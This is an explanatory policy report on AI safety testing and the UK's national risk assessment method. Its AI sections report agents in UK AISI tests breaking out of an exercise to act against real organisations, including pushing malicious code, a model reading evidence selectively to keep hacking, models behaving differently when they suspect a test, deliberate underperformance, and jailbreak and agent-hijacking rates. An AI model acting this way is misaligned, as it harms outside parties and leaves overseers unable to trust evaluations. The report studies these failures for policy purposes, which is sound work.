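If every model fails a pass-or-fail test, the result doesn't show which has the strongest safeguards, so the time needed to break them is more informative. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A government could base a rule on this measure, for instance by barring companies from releasing a model until its safeguards withstand a set number of hours of expert attack. Setting that number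 would still require judgement, because a determined group might spend weeks trying to break the safeguards.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one of the institute's own tests went wrong in July 2026. AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To measure the most each model could do, the testers allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. They ran the task 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, including by trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

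| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other five models had no failures, but this offers limited reassurance because they averaged only about nine runs each. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that agents in later runs found and used, so one bad run could have led to others.

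Some of the runs also contained a mistake in the instructions, which led agents to treat the task as impossible within the rules when it was not. UK AISI says this doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because agents also broke out of the exercise when they had everything they needed. The institute can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions. The 21% is therefore good evidence that the behaviour is possible, but a poor estimate of the risk from ordinary use.

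The institute's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Because of the incident, staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. The institute is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

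The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) quotes the centre as promising "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research".

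A September 2025 evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions during a task. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. Government agencies can use these results when choosing a model for their staff.

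The standards behind such tests are less open. Nolan (2026) reports that in August the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, and that critics feared the secrecy would give some companies a head start. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to answer them. Withholding the pass mark is harder to defend, because outsiders need it to judge how much a pass means.

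Public documents also reveal little about how test results affect national risk assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular test raised or lowered the government's rating of any risk. A UK government factsheet says that ministers will use AISI's trends report to inform policy decisions. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked for the science department's assessment of whether risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied by describing the institute's purpose and its work with the national security community, but did not say whether the modelling was adequate.

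The link between testing and politics has been easier to trace in Washington. In September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation organisation METR, testified about the recent incidents. He argued that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

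### When a model suspects a test

A test can predict how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves similarly in both situations. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, just as a driver slows down near a police car. It might also behave worse if it treats the test as a game in which nobody can get hurt.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the internet open. In July the company had attributed the first three mainly to this operational failure, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated.

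The September assessment withdrew that explanation. Researchers reran parts of the worst case, which involved Mythos 5, and changed the evidence available to the model. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reading the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. Testers should therefore be wary of taking a model's written reasoning as proof of what it believed.

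Anthropic's checks before release had not shown a risk of misconduct this serious, partly because it was rare. The company's July search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, which involved six runs. At that rate, a tester who carried out 1,000 similar runs would have only about a 4% chance of seeing such a run. The company also admits that it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

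Anthropic then built a replica of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. A regulator could not tell from the two percentages alone whether training had improved the newer models or whether they were better at spotting a test and behaved well because of it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is correct.

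CMS's *New Frontier AI Trends Report released* notes that AISI found some models could deliberately underperform when told to. If a model can do this without testers noticing, a low score is weaker evidence of low ability than the same score from a model that can't.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also assess their own models, and a government that relies on these assessments needs somebody to check them. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, was low. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that safeguards would probably stop the most harmful behaviour.

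In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

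This is more useful to a government than simple agreement would have been. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the conclusion no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, and officials should ask for a new review whenever one does. If safety rested on good monitoring, it might carry over to the next model.

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after it commented.

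In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much greater access and deals with the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for people to manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A threshold is less useful when people disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

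Greater access made the evidence harder for readers to check. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know what is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement.

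### The auditors promised under the US accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December.

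The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By the same day, each company should announce a process for controls that keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer's tests. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

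The timetable gives an owner and a date for each step, which is more than many risk assessments do. But the auditors will be in place up to a month before the standards, and until the standards exist they can't report breaches of them. The timetable also sets no date for publishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. Until it does, an auditor who finds a serious weakness can tell the company's board, but the board will decide whether to fix it.

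## The reasonable worst-case scenario in the UK's national assessment

To decide how much attention AI deserves, the UK government compares it with dangers such as floods, pandemics and power cuts in its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking of the most serious risks to the country. Officials describe a single severe version of each risk and score its likelihood and impact so that they can plot such different risks on one chart. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, found that officials had treated pandemic influenza as the country's most serious emergency risk since 2005 but had not planned for a coronavirus pandemic.

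### How officials make the assessment

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, consults experts on which risks to include and assigns each risk to a lead department, such as the health department for pandemics. The 2019 assessment covered more than 130 risks and left out any with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next year or two.

The lead department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst plausible form of the risk. According to the method for the 2019 edition, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, every department has to do this because officials might otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

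The department then estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* gives five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. For malicious acts, assessors weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the result into a percentage.

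Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The department scores each from 0 to 5 and combines the scores into one. The table shows the likelihood bands from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) beside two impact scales from the 2020 register, reproduced in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*.

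| Score | Likelihood | Deaths in the UK | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Under £10 million |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | £10 million–£100 million |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | £100 million–£1 billion |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | £1 billion–£10 billion |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Over £10 billion |

Panels of outside and government experts challenge the scores. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each panel now has an independent chair. The Cabinet Office plots the risks on a matrix of likelihood against impact and publishes a less detailed version, the National Risk Register. In the register, it merges some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plots only each group's average position, so readers can't tell whether a group contains one extreme risk or several moderate ones.

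The scales can give very different risks the same score. An accident that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed 820,000 would both get the top score for deaths. The two time periods also distort comparisons. If an attack and an accident each have a 2% chance of happening in any year, the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3 for likelihood, while the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4. The government uses the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats change faster. That is a good reason to review them more often, but officials could still convert both figures to a yearly chance before plotting them.

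### What the likelihood of one scenario means

A loss curve shows the chance of losing at least each possible amount. In this invented example, a storm and a chemical accident can each happen at most once in five years, and each kills exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 people if it happens.

| | Storm | Chemical accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 10 deaths | 50% | 6% |
| Chance of at least 100 deaths | 10% | 4% |
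| Chance of at least 1,000 deaths | 0.5% | 3% |
| Expected deaths | 18.5 | 31.2 |

Suppose a storm has a 40% chance of killing 10 people, a 9.5% chance of killing 100 and a 0.5% chance of killing 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 18.5. If the lead department chooses the version that kills 1,000 people, the likelihood in the assessment is 0.5%, although the chance of a deadly storm is 50%. Multiplying 0.5% by 1,000 gives 5 deaths, about a quarter of the expected number, because it leaves out the milder storms.

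The choice of scenario can also reverse the ranking. If both departments describe an event that kills 1,000 people, the accident scores 3 for likelihood and the storm scores 2. If both describe an event that kills 100, the accident still scores 3 but the storm scores 4. A minister who reads only the matrix would then worry more about the storm, even though its expected death toll is lower.

The 2019 method required a scenario to be "challenging yet plausible", which does not specify how likely it should be. One department might choose a one-in-ten event and another a one-in-200 event. A stricter rule would have every department describe the largest loss with at least a 1% chance of happening. The storm would then be listed as 100 deaths and the accident as 1,000. This rule would work for floods, which have long records, but nobody has the data to estimate that loss for a terrorist attack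 or an AI failure.

Officials can easily confuse the likelihood of a hazard with that of its worst case. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. The 3% applies to a flu pandemic of any severity, not to one that kills 750,000 people. Even the worst of the three, in 1918–19, killed about 228,000 people in Britain.

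A pandemic's likelihood score can depend on whether it covers any pandemic or only one as severe as the scenario. A 3% yearly chance of any pandemic is about 14% over five years, which scores 4. If only one pandemic in three were as severe as the scenario, the five-year chance of one that severe would be 4.9%, which scores 3. The 2026 guide gives a pandemic a score of 4 and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Since a 14% chance of any pandemic would also score 4, readers can't tell from the score alone whether it is for a pandemic that severe or for any pandemic.

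People also mistake the scenario for a forecast. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, warned of this in 2010. Mark Sedwill, who headed the civil service when Covid-19 arrived, said the opposite problem arose a decade later. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports his evidence that the government acted slowly because it focused on how likely the worst case was and gave too little attention to what was likely to happen.

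### The Royal Academy of Engineering's review

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the method, which no outside body had reviewed before. The reviewers consulted more than 130 people and organisations, including the departments that write the assessment and the local emergency planners who use it. They delivered 13 recommendations that September.

The Royal Academy of Engineering warned against relying too heavily on a single scenario, because different versions of a risk can require different responses. It also found that officials had assumed, without clearly telling departments, that preparing for the worst case would also prepare the country for milder and likelier versions. That assumption is plausible when the versions differ only in size, since a town with enough pumps for a large flood has enough for a small one. It is less plausible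 for diseases, because a milder one may spread differently and need different equipment. The Academy therefore recommended a range of scenarios for each risk, though it acknowledged that these take a lot of work and that readers may assume the published versions are the only possible ones.

Departments also assessed their risks mostly in isolation. In one of the Academy's examples, severe weather causes a flood, the flood damages electricity equipment and the resulting power cut disables communications. Four departments could each write a sensible scenario without any of them describing the whole chain. The Academy recommended a cross-government study to map such links.

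Long-term risks, which the government calls chronic, fitted the method badly. Antimicrobial resistance, for instance, kills people every year but has no single event that a department could describe as its worst case. The Academy recommended assessing chronic risks in a separate but linked process. It also found that a short assessment period leaves too little time to build new defences, while a long one can make it unclear who should act. It suggested reviewing each risk as often as that risk changes.

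The Academy's most radical proposal was to replace likelihood on the matrix with preparedness. A risk would then move as departments trained staff or bought equipment, whereas on the current matrix it may stay in the same place for years whatever the government does. Ministers could see the gap between how prepared the country is and how prepared it should be. This would make the findings easier to act on, but it would not help a minister choose between two equally harmful and equally neglected risks when one is a hundred times as likely as the other. The Academy accepted that likelihood is still useful for natural hazards and for risks where the response can't expand quickly, and suggested a trial on one risk first.

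### The coronavirus pandemic that officials left out

Before Covid-19, the assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease. Hallett sets out the figures from the last three editions, in which casualties are people harmed but not killed:

| Edition | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population as casualties | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |
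| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million casualties | 101–1,000 deaths, 2,000–10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million casualties | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |

Officials had no scenario with a death toll between about 1,000 and 750,000. Covid-19 fell within that range, killing more than 200,000 people in the UK despite long lockdowns.

The health department based the smaller scenario entirely on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. Its expert committee had called a new infectious disease likely but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department nevertheless planned only for an outbreak too small to become a pandemic.

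Several witnesses told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett disagreed, because SARS and a later coronavirus disease, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She was judging with hindsight, and she accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. But officials could have noticed the gap without predicting Covid-19, because their own experts had told them that the size of the next outbreak was unknown.

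The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about the government's response. For influenza, officials ignored countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus. For the emerging disease, officials assumed in the 2019 edition that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The two scenarios therefore could not be compared directly, although the common method was meant to allow such comparisons. Neither scenario gave planners a reason to prepare contact tracing for a disease that was already spreading across the country.

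Hancock told the inquiry that the government had planned for large numbers of people to fall ill instead of trying to prevent it. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed, since officials also need a plan for when prevention fails. An estimate that leaves out countermeasures is still useful. If a measure would cut deaths from 820,000 to 200,000, officials need the first number to know that it would save 620,000 lives. But the government was wrong to treat those deaths as inevitable and plan mainly for the consequences.

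Government scientists had repeatedly pointed out such weaknesses. Mark Walport, then the chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the assessment fairly effectively to handle emergencies but only "variably" to decide on prevention. He raised it again twice in 2014. In July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, warned that the method did not adequately capture links between risks. Eight months later, the government imposed a lockdown without having assessed the side effects of one. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

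The assessment also gave false reassurance. Editions from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for the plan, the government could not produce it. The only documents on SARS and MERS that the inquiry received were interim plans from two health agencies. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team behind the assessment from 2016 to 2020, replied that no government can plan for everything. Her team aimed to build general capabilities that it could adapt quickly, and it didn't have the staff to write several pandemic scenarios. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a whole, since three scenarios for each of 130 risks would mean writing and reviewing 390. It is less convincing for pandemics, which officials had ranked as the most serious risk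 for over a decade.

The assessment correctly identified a pandemic as a leading danger, but one pandemic is not enough evidence to judge whether its estimate of 3% a year was well calibrated. It failed mainly as a guide to action. Hallett found that the government's plans were too weakly linked to the assessment, so officials gave too little thought to the testing, tracing and isolation that a new disease would require.

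### What the government changed

The 2022 edition included more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, and moved chronic risks to a separate process. The Cabinet Office also began adding a second scenario when it would have substantially different impacts or need different planning.

The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* quotes Hallett's July 2024 recommendation to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. She wanted the UK's governments to assess a wider range of scenarios, consider prevention as well as consequences, and analyse how different risks might combine. In January 2025, the UK government replied that it had already brought more external challenge into the assessment, and agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario in isolation. The Cabinet Office's July update, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), marks the recommendation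 for simpler government structures as closed but not the one on risk assessment.

The UK government published its latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. Only eight of its 95 entries are extra scenarios linked to another entry, and the government still writes one reasonable worst case for each risk. The three flood entries differ by type of flooding (tidal, river and surface water) rather than by severity.

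The pandemic scenario now concerns "disease X", an unknown pathogen, and the Cabinet Office says that planning covers all five routes of transmission instead of being based on influenza. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), a more detailed study by the UK's public health agency, also covers diseases that spread through the air, by contact, through blood or sex, through the gut and by carriers such as insects. Like the national assessment, it uses one reasonable worst case for each risk.

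The government gives three main reasons for keeping the method. A consistent approach lets planners compare risks, leaving out extreme versions keeps preparations proportionate, and many emergencies have the same consequences whatever their cause. The third is the strongest, because a hospital needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cuts off the power. But Covid-19 exposed the limits of that reasoning, since preparations for treating large numbers of sick people do not provide a system for tracing their contacts.

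The government has therefore met the recommendation only in part. Planning for five routes of transmission covers more kinds of disease, but the public guide gives only one level of severity, with a note that more or less than 50% of people could fall ill. Two or three levels would help planners see which measures would work against a slower disease and which would fail against a faster one. The extra work would be modest if officials did this only for the few risks with the highest impact.

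The government has also kept lead departments because they provide clear accountability and relevant expertise. Hallett wanted to abolish them for emergencies that affect the whole of government, because the health department can't order the Home Office to build health facilities at the border or make the Treasury pay people to stay at home. Clear accountability is valuable only if the accountable department has the power to act. However, the government says it has strengthened the Cabinet Office's role and tested its plans in a large national pandemic exercise.

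Successful action can lead the government to remove a risk from the register. Defence Online (2026) reports that in 2026 the government removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK had reduced its dependence on Russian gas.

### Where AI appears

AI has no likelihood or impact score of its own in the public registers. The 2023 edition described it as a risk the government was still examining and listed it with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The 2025 edition classed it as a chronic risk, and the government discussed it further that year in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis.

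In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which covers risks to security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss of control. He did not say that the next register would include these scenarios. He also gave no likelihood or impact for them, so readers cannot use his answer to compare them with a pandemic or a power cut.

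The government added seven risks in July 2026, according to Defence Online. They include interference in the democratic process, "digital resilience failure", and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The digital resilience scenario draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. None of the additions described in the UK government's guide is a loss-of-control scenario. Instead, departments must show how AI and other chronic risks could make sudden emergencies worse. The guide notes, for example, that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

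This avoids counting the same danger twice, since an AI-assisted attack on a water company is already a cyberattack. But the wide likelihood bands could hide AI's effect. If AI raised the chance of a major attack from 6% to 24%, the score would stay at 4, while a much smaller rise, from 4% to 6%, would move it from 3 to 4. Publishing the estimated percentages with and without AI would solve this problem for risks that aren't too sensitive.

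Treating loss of control only as a chronic risk is harder to justify. The government defines acute risks as sudden events that need an emergency response, and an AI system that disabled a payment network or a power grid would fit that definition. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations without permission. Nobody can give a reliable probability for a far more serious case, but the lead department could still write the scenario. It would have to work out which services might fail, who could shut the system down and how long that would take.

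## Exploratory scenarios and simulation exercises

If the UK government added a loss-of-control scenario to its national assessment, it would still be planning for only one version of how control might be lost. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing whether to use multiple scenarios for its risks, and plans to apply the lessons from 2027. Government scientists already write several exploratory scenarios for AI, without assigning probabilities, so that officials can check how a policy would fare in each. Officials also test their plans in simulation exercises. Exercises before Covid-19 found serious gaps, but governments had closed few of them by the time the pandemic arrived.

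### How to build a set of scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes five futures that the office wrote in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team listed 27 uncertainties about AI and sorted them into five groups: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. For each group, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

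Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. To reduce the number, the team used a technique called morphological analysis, checking all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties and rejecting those that could not plausibly occur together. Rejecting the pair of low capability and high use, for instance, would remove the eight combinations that contain both. This left 13 combinations. The experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a story about each. The number of scenarios is a matter of choice, and the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four.

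The office scored each future from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Open access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open-source agents cause accidents and attacks | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Specialised systems replace workers and the public protests | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems fuel fraud and other crime | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
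| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A company launches an apparent general intelligence that nobody can fully test | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors leave | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The office left new UK policies out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also deliberately excluded futures that were mostly favourable, so the set's negative outlook is not evidence that AI will turn out badly. No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, so officials could not use the set to test how a policy would work if countries cooperated closely.

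Suppose a ministry is considering a safety rule that applies only to the largest AI companies. The rule could work in the Workforce and Knife Edge scenarios, where those companies control the best systems. It would achieve little in the Unpredictable and Wild West scenarios, where many other people can run or modify powerful models. The ministry might therefore extend the rule to anyone who modifies a model, then test the revised rule against all five scenarios.

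The office also looked for measures that would help in every scenario. It suggested reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use AI safely and strengthening international collaboration. Few officials would object to these measures, but they are too general to act on until someone specifies who should do what.

### Which assumptions 2026 has overtaken

The Government Office for Science stresses that its AI scenarios are not predictions, but it meant them to be plausible. Each scenario in the first set included turning points for 2025 that readers can now compare with events. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which replaced that set in June, provides much of the evidence for this comparison.

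| Scenario | A turning point imagined for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | No such disruption occurred |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow systems | General-purpose systems kept improving |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states begin to sell cheap, capable AI worldwide | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that cost far less to train than Western ones |
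| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new architecture eases fears that progress will stall | Training models to reason brought large gains without a new architecture |
| AI Disappoints | Investors flee and cause a brief financial crisis | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

The Wild West scenario provides the closest match and Knife Edge provides a partial one, which fits the office's warning that the real future would mix elements of several scenarios.

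The first set of scenarios was least reliable on the pace of progress. The lowest capability it considered for 2030 was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight, which AI agents had surpassed by 2026. The length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In the Knife Edge scenario, evaluators in about 2030 worry that an AI behaves well only because it recognises a test, a problem testers already faced in 2026.

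The new set therefore assumes much more capable AI. The AI Disappoints scenario became Slow Burn, in which progress slows but AI still writes nearly all code by 2030. The successor to the Wild West scenario has a capability score of 1 instead of 3, because the office now counts it as a slowdown. The office also separated job losses from the use of AI and added Augmented Growth, a more hopeful scenario in which allies agree on safety standards.

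Even the new lower limit may be too low. In both slow scenarios, AI systems in 2030 are still poor at producing novel insights, but AI had proved dozens of theorems by August 2026, two months after publication. Officials who test a policy on scientific research against Slow Burn would be using a scenario that is already out of date in mathematics. The first set took even longer to reach the public. Its report is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. The office could commit to revising a scenario as soon as AI passes the lowest level in the set.

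### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. Yet people often judge the longer story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe.

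A vivid scenario about AI could have the same effect on a minister. When the Government Office for Science discussed its five futures with 32 members of the public, the participants could picture the risks more easily than the benefits.

Splitting a question into many stories can also raise the total probability that people assign, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an experiment in which Philip Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock divided the possible futures into more detailed ones, with different election results, referendum outcomes, economic conditions and levels of hostility, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

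The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 instead of 1. After they adjusted their answers to add up to 1, their forecasts did not return to the original values, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

Forecasts can stay distorted even after their probabilities are scaled to total 100%. In an invented example, an expert gives a country a 20% chance of breaking up. An assessor then shows her six stories in which it breaks up and two in which it survives. She gives each break-up story 10% and each survival story 40%, for a total of 140%. Scaling these down to 100% puts the chance of a break-up at 60/140, or 43%. Her forecast has more than doubled because the assessor wrote more stories about break-up than survival.

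This is a good reason not to collect separate probabilities for every story, but imagining alternatives can still help. Some volunteers in the American forecasting tournament were trained in scenarios instead of probability. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, this training taught them to question assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Since the tournament's training improved accuracy, scenarios probably do less harm when forecasters have to make their probabilities add up.

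### Do scenarios change decisions?

Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to prepare governments for several futures, not to predict one. The Government Office for Science does not estimate probabilities for its scenarios, so they cannot be judged poorly calibrated. It argues that scenarios are most useful when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, because in that case more data would not produce a reliable probability.

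Officials with limited budgets may choose measures by counting the scenarios in which each one works, but this gives every scenario equal weight, whether or not they intend it. A measure that works in four of five scenarios does not necessarily have an 80% chance of working, since the fifth might be more likely than the other four combined. Officials can avoid this problem by choosing measures that cost little in every scenario or that prevent a disaster in at least one.

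A few studies have tested whether scenarios affect decisions. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) had transport experts judge long-term investments using several scenarios. The experts' overall confidence did not change, but they came to prefer more flexible investments. In an experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), management students who used scenario planning were less easily swayed by how a choice was worded. These studies are some evidence that scenarios change people's judgement in the short term, but they don't show that governments make better decisions years later. The office says that departments across government have used its AI scenarios to test policies, which is stronger evidence of demand for the scenarios than of their effect.

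### Three pandemic exercises

In an exercise, officials have to make decisions and deal with one another as they would in an emergency, which can reveal problems that are hard to see in a written plan. Two large exercises took place shortly before Covid-19.

In October 2016, more than 950 people from the UK's central and local government, health service and other bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the disease was already widespread. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons, including the need to work out how much extra demand social care could handle.

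The government had fully addressed only eight of the 22 by June 2020, partly because it had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. One success was an emergency bill that officials drafted after the exercise and later used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Social care was still badly prepared when Covid-19 arrived.

Cygnus began so late in an outbreak that it could not test whether the government could contain a new disease. A much smaller exercise eight months earlier, called Alice, was based on an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. Its participants asked for a better system for collecting data on patients' contacts and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. Both would have been useful in early 2020. An exercise can reveal only the gaps that its scenario tests, so one large exercise is a poor substitute for several small ones with different diseases.

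The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises with 19 federal agencies and 12 states, from January to August 2019. In the scenario, travellers bring a new influenza virus from China, and it infects 110 million Americans and kills 586,000. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge and where the money for a response would come from. They also found that American factories could not make enough protective equipment and other medical supplies.

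Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020, five months after the main exercise. Hospitals soon ran short of masks, and in March the government moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The government could not have built factories in those five months, but it could have decided who would be in charge.

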